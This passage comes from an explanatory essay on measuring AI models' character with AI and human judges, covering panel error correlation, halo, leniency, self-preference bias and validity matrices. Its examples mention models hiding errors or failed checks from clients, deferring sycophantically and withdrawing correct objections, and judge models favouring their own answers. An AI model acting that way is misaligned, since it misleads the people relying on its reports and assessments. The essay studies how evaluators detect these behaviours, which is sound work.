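The errors in this panel correlated .21, so ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right far more often, 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated .56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In the candour example, the errors correlate .50, and ten judges are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

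Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models that shared errors to the same degree could never raise that figure above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, these unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong, but 9 percent of them were.

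Choosing judges that make different mistakes helps, within limits, because a judge can be independent of the others simply by being inaccurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the trio from three companies on the same items.

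Both studies depended on an answer key, and nobody has one for candour. An evaluator can estimate how far judges agree about a trait. Finding the errors the judges share takes evidence from outside the panel, which most researchers get from people.

### Comparing judges with people

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in which honest or safe behaviour came at a cost. In one, a user who claims experience with a startup accelerator pushes back against a sound criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each transcript from 1 to 5. To check these scores, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 transcripts from across the scale, using the same rubric. The human ratings had an alpha of .73. Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated .84 with the average human rating, and the two were within a point of each other on 84 percent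 of the transcripts.

The judge agrees with individual raters about as well as they agree with one another, which is a respectable result. The .84 is higher than the .73 because it compares the judge with an average of five people, which contains less random error than any one person's rating, while the .73 compares individuals. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the judge would correlate roughly .74 with a single person.

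*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading an unfair comparison can be. It reanalysed human and AI ratings of code summaries, the notes programmers attach to code changes, and code readability. On summaries where the human raters disagreed about whether the content was adequate, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human score was .41 to .45, while the human raters' agreement with one another was about zero.

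He and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a person in place of the AI judge. They held out one of the three human raters, picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater as they had scored the AI. This rater also appeared to beat the other two, by .48 on Java code and .39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was only .26 and .30. The lead comes from how the summaries were chosen, since picking cases on which two raters disagree guarantees a poor result for those two but not for anyone else.

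The same effect works against the AI on summaries where all the human raters agreed. The humans score a perfect 1.00 on these by definition, so any outsider, human or not, will probably look worse. The fairest figures cover all the cases together. They show that the best AI judge from each original study did worse than a comparable person in all nine comparisons, though a couple of the gaps were small or uncertain. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve the results.

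A simpler approach is to compare single raters only with other single raters. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models dilemmas between two conflicting values, such as security and independence. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response expressed each value. On a sample of 150 responses, its ratings correlated .748 on average with those of three students, whose ratings correlated .760 with one another. Ratings from a second AI judge, Qwen3.6-plus, correlated .804 with GPT-4o's.

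These three numbers also give a rough test for shared error. If all raters respond to the same thing and their errors are independent, the correlation between an AI judge and a person should equal the square root of the product of the judge–judge and human–human correlations. In Zhang and colleagues' data, that is √(.804 × .760), or .78. The actual correlation is only slightly lower, so there is little sign that the AI judges share an error that the students don't.

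The result is different for *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual grammar and translation. Its AI judges correlated .83 with one another and its human raters .71, which predicts a correlation of .77 between a judge and a person, but the actual figure was .65. This suggests that the members of one group have something in common that the other group lacks. The test can't show which group, and it can't detect errors that both groups share.

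### The same verdict for different reasons

Petrova and Burden also gave people and the judge a checklist of desirable and problematic behaviours for each scenario, and asked them to mark which items had led to their score. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of marks match completely and 0 when they have nothing in common. The judge's F1 against the majority of people was .69 for desirable behaviours and .11 for problematic ones.

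So the judge and the people often gave a transcript the same low score for different reasons. Petrova and Burden suggest that the criteria may have been ambiguous or the annotation page awkward to use. Only eight of the 50 transcripts were clear failures, so the .11 may also rest on few cases. Still, for anyone who wants to measure character, it's the most worrying number in the study. If the judge marks a bookkeeping model down for flattery and a client marks it down for hiding an error, their "alignment" scores agree, but they haven't observed the same trait. A developer who relied on the score might then train the model to stop flattering clients without training it to stop hiding errors.

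An evaluator can check for this by collecting the messages raters cite along with their scores, then reporting how often raters agree on both. In the café owner's transcript, two raters who both score deference at 4 should also both cite message 4, where the model withdraws a correct objection.

### Why some ratings agree more easily

Raters agree more when a trait is concrete. A reader can see how long an answer is, but has to infer whether a model gave way out of deference or because it was persuaded. In the data that He and colleagues reanalysed, agreement between human raters was .75 on whether a summary contained the right content and about .50 on whether it was concise or fluent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar spread between human and AI raters on single samples, from an ICC of .51 for guardedness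 to .12 for deference.

Extreme cases are also easier to agree on. Petrova and Burden found that people's scores for the same transcript had a standard deviation (typical distance from their average) of .33 points for failures and 1.01 for borderline cases. Testing a judge only on extreme cases can therefore make it look better than it is on other cases.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, ran a check of this kind. They studied patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and humour, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score texts for each trait from 0 to 100. Two people compared pairs of texts, and each agreed with the judge 91 percent of the time. The judge had scored one text in every pair below 20 and the other above 70, so the result shows that it can distinguish a trait's presence from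 its absence. But the researchers also used a score of 50 as the cut-off for keeping texts, and the check doesn't show whether people would put a text on the same side of that line.

Extreme cases raise the ICC partly through simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 1. If the transcripts' true scores have a variance of 3, because some models behave very well and others very badly, the ICC is 3/4, or .75. If all the transcripts come from well-behaved commercial assistants and the variance is .5, the ICC falls to .33, even though the judge is just as accurate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.7 percent of its checklist decisions wrong. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from .01 to .68, depending only on how much the rated answers varied. A reliability figure for an AI judge therefore means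 little unless the evaluator also reports how much the cases varied.

Agreement also rises when researchers average ratings before comparing them. In *M-GATE*, one judge's ratings correlated .65 with one person's, while the average of three judges correlated .78 with the average of three people. The higher figure suits a benchmark that publishes averages, but not a company that acts on a single judge's reading of a single session.

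### Dividing the error among its sources

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all error as one kind and adding raters as the only way to reduce it. An evaluator comparing bookkeeping models also has to decide how many scenarios to stage and how often to run each one. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests with several sources of error, estimates the variance from each source and predicts how reliable a given design will be.

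Suppose that several models go through the same scenarios, and every judge reads every transcript. For ranking the models, these are the variances that matter, with invented values:

- **Model (.40):** lasting differences in candour between the models.
- **Model by judge (.10):** one judge is persistently kinder to one model than other judges are.
- **Model by scenario (.60):** a model is frank about taxes and evasive about late invoices.
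- **Run (.40):** the same model behaves differently when it meets the same scenario again.
- **Reading (.50):** whatever else varies when a judge reads one transcript.

With *J* judges, *S* scenarios and *R* runs of each, the error variance is:

.10 / *J* + .60 / *S* + .40 / (*S* *R*) + .50 / (*J* *S* *R*)

The *generalizability coefficient* is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and this error. It plays the same role as reliability in the earlier calculations.

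| Judges | Scenarios | Runs of each | Readings per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .20 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | .74 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 400 | .77 |
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 | .79 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 160 | .88 |

With one judge, the coefficient cannot exceed .80, because adding scenarios or runs does not reduce the judge's favouritism towards particular models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this argument about AI benchmarks in general, where the usual response to noisy results is to add more test items. Here, going from one judge to four raises the coefficient more than using ten times as many scenarios, and it takes less than half as many readings.

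The best design depends on the variances. If judges barely differed but models behaved very differently from one scenario to the next, the money would be better spent on adding scenarios than judges. An evaluator can estimate these variances with a small pilot study, although estimates from three or four judges are very imprecise.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated data. Three AI judges rate 120 short letters in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Each judge uses four wordings of the same rubric and rates every letter five times with each wording. A judge's repeated ratings with the same wording agree very closely, with a median alpha of .93. But the coefficient for a single rating by one judge with one wording is .74, because the other judges and wordings would have ranked the letters differently. If the level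 of the scores matters as well as the ranking, it drops to .67. Five runs with the same judge and wording raise the .74 to .78, while four ratings, from two judges using two wordings each, raise it to .88.

Kishore also built a hidden flaw into the data. The simulated AI judges reward longer letters more than the simulated human raters do. Since all three judges share this preference, it counts as a real difference between letters in generalizability theory and makes the scores look more reliable. The judges' average correlates .88 with the human average, well above the usual standard of .70. The flaw appears only when Kishore tests whether the gap between AI and human scores grows with the length of the letter. An evaluator can run that test only for a bias they already suspect, and it works only if the human raters don't have the same bias.

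## Which biases do human and AI raters bring?

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a rater can look accurate without having noticed anything about the target. Most people are fairly polite and few are very funny, so a rater who describes everyone as fairly polite and not very funny will be reasonably accurate. A rater can do the same with AI assistants, even with only a rough idea of what they are usually like.

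In this invented example, the first two columns give the true scores. Rater 1 describes the typical assistant without opening the bookkeeping model's logs, while Rater 2 reads all forty sessions.

| Trait | Typical assistant | This model | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Caution | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Candour | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deference | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Humour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

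Each rater's scores correlate .76 with this model's true scores. But a client choosing between assistants needs to know how this one differs from the rest, and it is less candid and more deferential. Rater 1 missed both differences. Rater 2 caught them but misjudged the model's manners and jokes. Subtracting the typical profile reduces all of Rater 1's scores to zero, while Rater 2's remaining scores correlate .69 with the model's true differences from that profile.

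Cronbach split accuracy into four components, which apply when a rater scores several targets on several traits:

- **Elevation:** whether the rater's scores are right on average.
- **Differential elevation:** whether the rater knows which targets score higher overall.
- **Stereotype accuracy:** whether the rater knows which traits run high in general.
- **Differential accuracy:** whether the rater knows which target is high on which trait.

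Rater 1 would do well on the first and third across a whole market of assistants, but could not do well on the others. Stereotype accuracy raises a correlation across one target's traits, like the .76, but not a correlation across many targets on one trait, like those Connelly and Ones pooled, because a rater who gives every target the same candour score captures none of the differences between them. Evaluators can correct the first kind of correlation by subtracting the average profile, but they need ratings of many models to estimate that average.

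### Halo and leniency in a table of scores

A lenient rater scores everything too high. A rater showing the halo effect lets one general impression determine the score for every trait. In the next table, each cell gives a model's scores for candour, caution and politeness, in that order, and the halo effect comes from politeness.

| Model | True scores | Lenient rater | Rater with a halo |
|---|---|---|---|
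| A | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 4, 2, 3 | 5, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |

Leniency raises every trait's average from 3 to 4 but doesn't change the order of the models or the correlations between traits. Halo keeps the averages at 3 but makes A look the most candid of the three models, when it is the least. It also raises the correlation between any two traits from its true value of −.5 to 1, as the last column shows. An evaluator therefore needs to check both averages and correlations to detect both biases.

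Ratings of candour and caution may correlate highly because of a halo effect or because candid models really are more cautious. One check is to correlate one rater's candour scores with a different rater's caution scores. If this correlation is well below the one within each rater's own scores, the difference is probably halo. The check won't detect a halo that arises because a model charms both raters.

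A person's warmth can change how people rate their other traits. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent, looks and mannerisms appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. A friendly chatbot may well get the same benefit, and users in Zou's study who enjoyed planning a trip rated their chatbot as more conscientious. An evaluator could test this by rewriting a transcript in a colder tone, keeping every fact and tool call, and asking raters to score both versions for candour.

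The usual remedy for halo in AI judges is to ask about one trait per call, which also affects leniency. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had judges check responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. In one response, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked all 57 rules at once. Judges contradicted themselves in this way more often as the list grew, and were almost always more lenient with the longer list. Prompting them to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help.

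This is a good argument against asking for 38 dimensions in one call, but it doesn't show that the stricter verdict is right, since a judge with only one rule to check may go looking for a violation. Separate calls also don't remove the halo effect, because the judge reads the same charming transcript each time.

The wording of the question can also raise or lower a judge's ratings. In a small pilot, *How Grok's flattery offended me and how that led to a pilot*, Grok gave a philosophical dialogue 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it like a teacher. When asked to be maximally critical, it criticized the same dialogue for "fundamental superficiality". Evaluators can ask both how candid a model was and how evasive it was, and combine the answers as Meyer and colleagues did with questionnaires. This corrects for a judge that tends to pick high numbers but not for halo, since a judge with a favorable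 overall impression of the model will rate it very candid and not at all evasive.

Leniency also produces a version of Cronbach's problem. If 95 of 100 sessions are honest, a judge that passes all of them is right 95 percent of the time but misses all five dishonest ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes AI judges that come close to passing everything. Majority voting helped only slightly. Treating an output as suspect if even a few judges flagged it worked better.

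Evaluators can also correct for a judge's leniency by using its known error rates. Suppose people check a sample and find that a judge flags 70 percent of misleading sessions and 2 percent of honest ones. If the judge then flags 9 percent of a new model's sessions, the share that were really misleading is about (.09 − .02) / (.70 − .02), or 10 percent. A regression method from AICET likewise models each judge's two error rates. With only five human-labelled datasets for calibration, it cut the maximum error to 1.2 percent, half that of the best panel of 14 models. The correction improves the estimate of the total but doesn't identify which sessions were misleading, and it fails if the new model misleads people in ways that the judge misses more often.

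### Judges that prefer their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked on a clinical platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. To measure bias, the researchers took the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 3.

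All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from .32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric left the average about the same, at 1.26. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between .53 and .62. It showed no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

Counting how often judges prefer their own answers would have given a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of its rivals', but the other judges also ranked them first by a wide margin, and its bias was only .97. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers just 18.8 percent of the time and still ranked them higher than it should have. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for often confusing quality with bias in this way, or assuming that people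 and AI judges use a rating scale in the same way. Raw scores can mislead too. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers .75 points less than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7 percent of its rivals' because it scored other models' answers even more harshly.

Hiding the models' names didn't eliminate these judges' bias. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions made it slightly smaller, by .09 places, so the judges probably aren't favoring themselves on purpose. More likely, a model writes the kind of answer it considers good, then ranks answers of that kind highly, including its own.

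If so, models should also favour answers from other models by the same developer. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family, including their own, 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. They caution that this can't separate family preference from self-preference. But if judges were neutral about their sibling's answers, averaging the two judges in each family would have roughly halved the bias, to about .6. The bias didn't fall at all, so judges seem to favour their sibling's answers almost as much as their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, also found a preference in nine of 12 pairings between different models built on Qwen.

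Using judges from several families dilutes the bias, but one vote in eight can still change a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth in the medical ranking with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. If each model's vote for itself is excluded, Sol drops to about 4.67 and Sonnet to 4.47, which reverses their order. That calculation still includes a vote from another model in Sol's family. A stricter evaluator would exclude the whole family, but then each model would be scored by a slightly different panel.

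Other studies find a more mixed pattern. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 judges pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as equally good. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer, in both orders of presentation, 74 percent of the time, against 43 percent for comparable answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own only 19 percent of the time, against 42 percent for comparable answers. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overrate Claude's answers, however, Claude may be right to prefer the alternatives.

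Some apparent self-preference reflects a judge's lack of ability. A judge that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer, but it would approve the same mistake from anyone. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using stand-ins of matched ability, measured self-preference on a set of maths problems fell by 99 percent on average. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, seven of 11 models still showed significant self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong evidence that its three judges were more lenient towards models from their own families. Judges' preferences may affect ratings less when they look for a definite failure than when they rank eight competent medical answers, and ratings of character include both kinds of task.

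Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy based on the idea that a familiar style creates a halo effect. They had the most biased judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most criteria was preferred. This reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

### Longer answers score higher

In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it. In the consultations, the gap reached three places. Longer answers may have earned some of this advantage, since completeness was one of the five criteria. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still scored well when paired with unrelated questions.

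Rewriting the same answer gives better evidence of bias than comparing different answers. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed its choice between two answers 36.6 percent of the time after a change in length, and 39.4 percent after a rewrite as a comprehensive list. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency in choosing between two close answers, but list formatting should have little effect on a rater judging substance.

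An evaluator can compare only transcripts of similar length, or estimate the effect of length on scores and subtract it. Both methods risk undervaluing candour, because telling people things they don't want to hear takes extra words. If a franker model had reminded the café owner about the oven, a correction for length would have lowered its score. It would be safer to write the same disclosure in ten words and in fifty and see whether the judge scores them differently.

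### The judge's own character and the company it keeps

Developers now train their models' characters deliberately, so a model that judges character also has a trained character. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score identical stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own model family.

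This suggests that a judge measures other models against its own character more than it favors itself or models from its own family. A very tactful judge might mark down every blunt bookkeeper, whoever built it. Excluding a model's votes for itself would not correct this, and neither would mixing families if all the developers had trained their models to be tactful. Evaluators could choose judges with different characters and publish each one's scores separately. Chang and colleagues partly do this by estimating a separate "lens" for each judge, but someone still has to decide whose standard of bluntness is right.

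A judge's ratings can also depend on what it sees besides the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, a model answered a question, read the opinions of six named people, and answered again. Judges rated the second answer twice, with and without seeing the opinions. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when it saw the opinions and all six people were right, and lower ratings when it saw them and all six were wrong. Ratings from Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini shifted in the opposite direction, and Qwen2.5's ratings hardly changed. The answers were identical each time, so the shifts came entirely from the judges. Averaging a panel's ratings could hide these shifts, because opposite shifts cancel out.

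The researchers suggest that judges could first rate an answer without the surrounding discussion, then report whether seeing the discussion changes their rating. This works for factual answers, but for many traits the discussion is the evidence. For example, a judge has to read what the café owner wrote to tell whether the bookkeeping model gave way to pressure.

### What people expect before they start

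Names matter much more to human raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a web page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Someone working with GPT-3.5 might have read that it was GPT-5. They then used the model to create an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

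People who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who had read a deflated one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of people's finished work depended on which model they had actually used, and not detectably on the description they had read. Changes in their opinion of the model were related to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but hardly at all to the quality of their work.

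That last result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only about .30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. A measure that noisy is unlikely to predict anything well. The ratings also concerned intelligence and usefulness, and people may be more or less suggestible when they rate candour. But the lasting effect of the description doesn't depend on GPT-5's scores, and that effect is reason enough to doubt a user's opinion of a famous model.

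Hiding the model's name does little to reduce bias in AI judges but is well worth doing for human raters. This has to happen before the conversation, not just before the rating. On the acronym task, people with high expectations sent more and shorter messages, mostly orders, while those with low expectations worked more collaboratively with the model. Expectations had therefore changed the transcript itself, so even a second reader who knew nothing about the model would be reading a conversation shaped by the sales pitch. Experienced users may recognise a model from its style even when its name is hidden.

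### Calibrating judges against people

A bias that every judge shares can survive most of these remedies, so evaluators also check judges against people. In *CAREBench*, a calibrated average that gave three AI judges different weights agreed better with human annotators than a plain average did. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a more thorough approach. Researchers trained a judge on experts' ratings of critiques, and it then agreed better with the experts on critiques it hadn't seen. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge hadn't merely learned the experts' taste in style. But most of the improvement came from judging low-quality critiques better, and AI models had written many of those.

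Evaluators can also use cases where they already know the answer. Without an answer key, the open-weight judges in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. To test a judge of candour, an evaluator can write transcripts in which the model plainly saw a failed check and hid it, then see whether the judge scores them near the bottom, though real evasions are usually less obvious.

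A judge also picks up human raters' biases through calibration. If raters score a model higher because they know its name or enjoy its warmth, a judge trained to match them will learn to reward the same things, and its agreement with people will go up.

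## Do ratings match behaviour measured in other ways?

Human and AI raters may agree that a model is candid only because it is polite. A count of how many planted accounting errors the model reported to its client doesn't depend on the impression the model makes. If the models that raters call candid also report more of these errors, the ratings probably reflect candour to some extent. But one correlation isn't conclusive, because capable models may both find more errors and make a better general impression. Psychologists address this problem by comparing several traits and several methods at once.

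### Reading a table of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed putting all the correlations into one table. In the invented matrix below, evaluators measure candour and politeness in a large group of models in three ways. The models fill in a questionnaire, an AI judge scores their transcripts, and a program counts the planted errors they report, for candour, and the messages in which they thank the client, for politeness.

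| | Questionnaire: candour | Questionnaire: politeness | Judge: candour | Judge: politeness | Count: candour | Count: politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: candour | (.95) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire: politeness | .70 | (.94) | | | | |
| Judge: candour | **.35** | .33 | (.85) | | | |
| Judge: politeness | .38 | **.40** | .60 | (.88) | | |
| Count: candour | **.10** | .05 | **.45** | .15 | (.80) | |
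| Count: politeness | .12 | **.15** | .30 | **.55** | .10 | (.90) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The bold ones are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. They measure convergent validity, so they should be clearly above zero. This holds for the judge's scores against the counts (.45 and .55), but mostly not for the questionnaire's (.10 and .15).

The bold figures should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The questionnaire's candour score correlates .35 with the judge's candour score but .38 with the judge's politeness score, so it may only be measuring pleasantness. The judge's candour score does better against the counts, correlating .45 with reported errors and .30 with thank-yous.

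A stricter test compares the bold figures with the correlation between two traits measured by the same method. The judge's scores for candour and politeness correlate .60, which is more than either score correlates with the count for the same trait. The two counts correlate only .10, so candid models aren't much politer than others, and most of the .60 is probably halo. The judge's candour score therefore reflects candour to some extent, but also a good deal of general impression. Campbell and Fiske's last test is whether the traits are related in the same pattern under every method, which requires at least three traits.

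Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that are as different as possible. Agreement between two AI judges that read the same transcript with the same rubric is near the reliability end, even if different companies built them.

Most of the published multitrait-multimethod matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected showed poor validity. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of one another's courtesy and honesty correlated .74, nearly as high as the reliability of either rating, but their honesty ratings correlated only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. In another study, 166 people rated their peers' intelligence and effort, and the researcher measured both objectively. Peers' ratings of intelligence correlated .46 with measured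 intelligence and .46 with measured effort. The two ratings correlated .66, but the two objective measures correlated only .10.

Low correlations between different traits mean little unless correlations for the same trait are high. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two methods of inferring psychological profiles from text. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated .06 on average, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. The paper takes the low correlations between traits as a sign that neither method confuses one trait with another, but random scores would produce the same pattern.

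AI personas can pass these tests fairly often. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to simulated users with constructed personalities and used an AI judge to score their open-ended answers. Different methods of measuring the same trait correlated .73 on average, and 68 percent of the comparisons met all three criteria. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always passed. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are closely related, passed the tests of discriminant validity only about 30 to 65 percent of the time. As in earlier persona studies, though, both methods partly reflect the same instructions.

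### Twenty-five models measured three ways

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras measured 25 ordinary models from 17 developers by questionnaire, by raters and by counts taken directly from the models' text. Many earlier studies used questionnaires written for people, so a poor match with behaviour might only have meant that human traits don't suit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or declining harmless requests.

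Each model answered every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. Of the 300 items, 240 asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and 60 described a situation and offered four responses. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept 100 of them in five scales:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
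- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** treating ambiguous requests with caution or refusing them.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help.

Contreras gave every model 20 everyday prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. In one prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. In another, an accounting department needs a name for its kickball team. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) covered all 2,500 replies, though no judge rated models from its own company. Separately, 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies. People and judges rated replies on the same five statements, such as "The AI deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment".

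The table shows how closely the methods agreed on the average scores of the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
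| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People and judges agreed fairly well about every trait except deference, while the models' self-reports hardly matched either. Guardedness shows this mismatch most clearly, because people rated it most reliably and agreed most with the judges about it. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report was slightly below average for guardedness, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-report was two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above average.

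Self-reports were mostly weak predictors of the behaviour counts, as they were of the observer ratings. Self-rated verbosity correlated .12 with the number of words per reply, .26 with the number of disclaimers, and .35, its highest correlation, with offers of further help. Self-rated *guardedness* correlated .46 with word count, so it predicted length better than self-rated verbosity did. That is a failure of discriminant validity, although one or two of the 30 correlations in that comparison would be this strong by chance.

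The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual internal measures. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every scale, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at least .965 with scores from the last 15. But when Contreras compared the 1-to-5 items with the situational items written for the same tendencies, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07, so it was unlikely that both would match behaviour.

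The scoring key suggests one reason for the gap. Contreras wrote about half of the items in reverse, but all the items within each of the five final scales are scored in the same direction. Disagreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items raises a model's responsiveness score, and agreeing with any of the 16 guardedness items raises its guardedness score. A tendency to agree therefore doesn't cancel out within a scale. Meyer and colleagues found that this tendency accounts for most of the differences between models' answers to a human questionnaire. It couldn't produce five separate scales by itself, but it could hide much of what they were meant to measure. Contreras has good grounds for saying that human vocabulary doesn't cause the gap, but the agree–disagree format still could.

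The prompts may also have given some traits little chance to appear. One was a question about when the Roman Empire fell, which gives a model no reason to be guarded. On the four prompts meant to test guardedness, including a request for a thriller scene about getting a fake driver's licence, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings rose from −.14 to .35. This increase is based on about seven ratings per model and could be chance, but it would be expected if the other prompts were mostly irrelevant to the trait.

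### Correcting for noisy ratings

Some of these correlations could be low only because the ratings are noisy. Random error in either measure weakens a correlation, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula that estimates what the correlation would be without it. If *r_xy* is the observed correlation, and *r_xx* and *r_yy* are the reliabilities of the two measures:

corrected correlation = *r_xy* / √(*r_xx* × *r_yy*)

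Models' self-reports of verbosity correlate .40 with people's ratings. The self-reports have a reliability of .994, and the ratings .31. With ratings this noisy, even a perfect match would be expected to show a correlation of only about .56, the square root of .994 × .31. Dividing .40 by .56 gives a noise-corrected correlation of about .71, so the self-reports may track models' verbosity fairly well.

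For guardedness, the ceiling is .78, and −.14 / .78 is −.18. Noise can't explain why those self-reports failed.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, relays cautions that the formula doesn't improve the measures and that its results aren't suited to significance tests. For example, the 95 percent interval around the observed verbosity correlation of .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Dividing both ends by .56 gives −.32 to 1.25, but no real correlation can exceed 1. The reliability of .31 is also only an estimate. The corrected correlation would be .90 if the reliability were .20, and .57 if it were .50.

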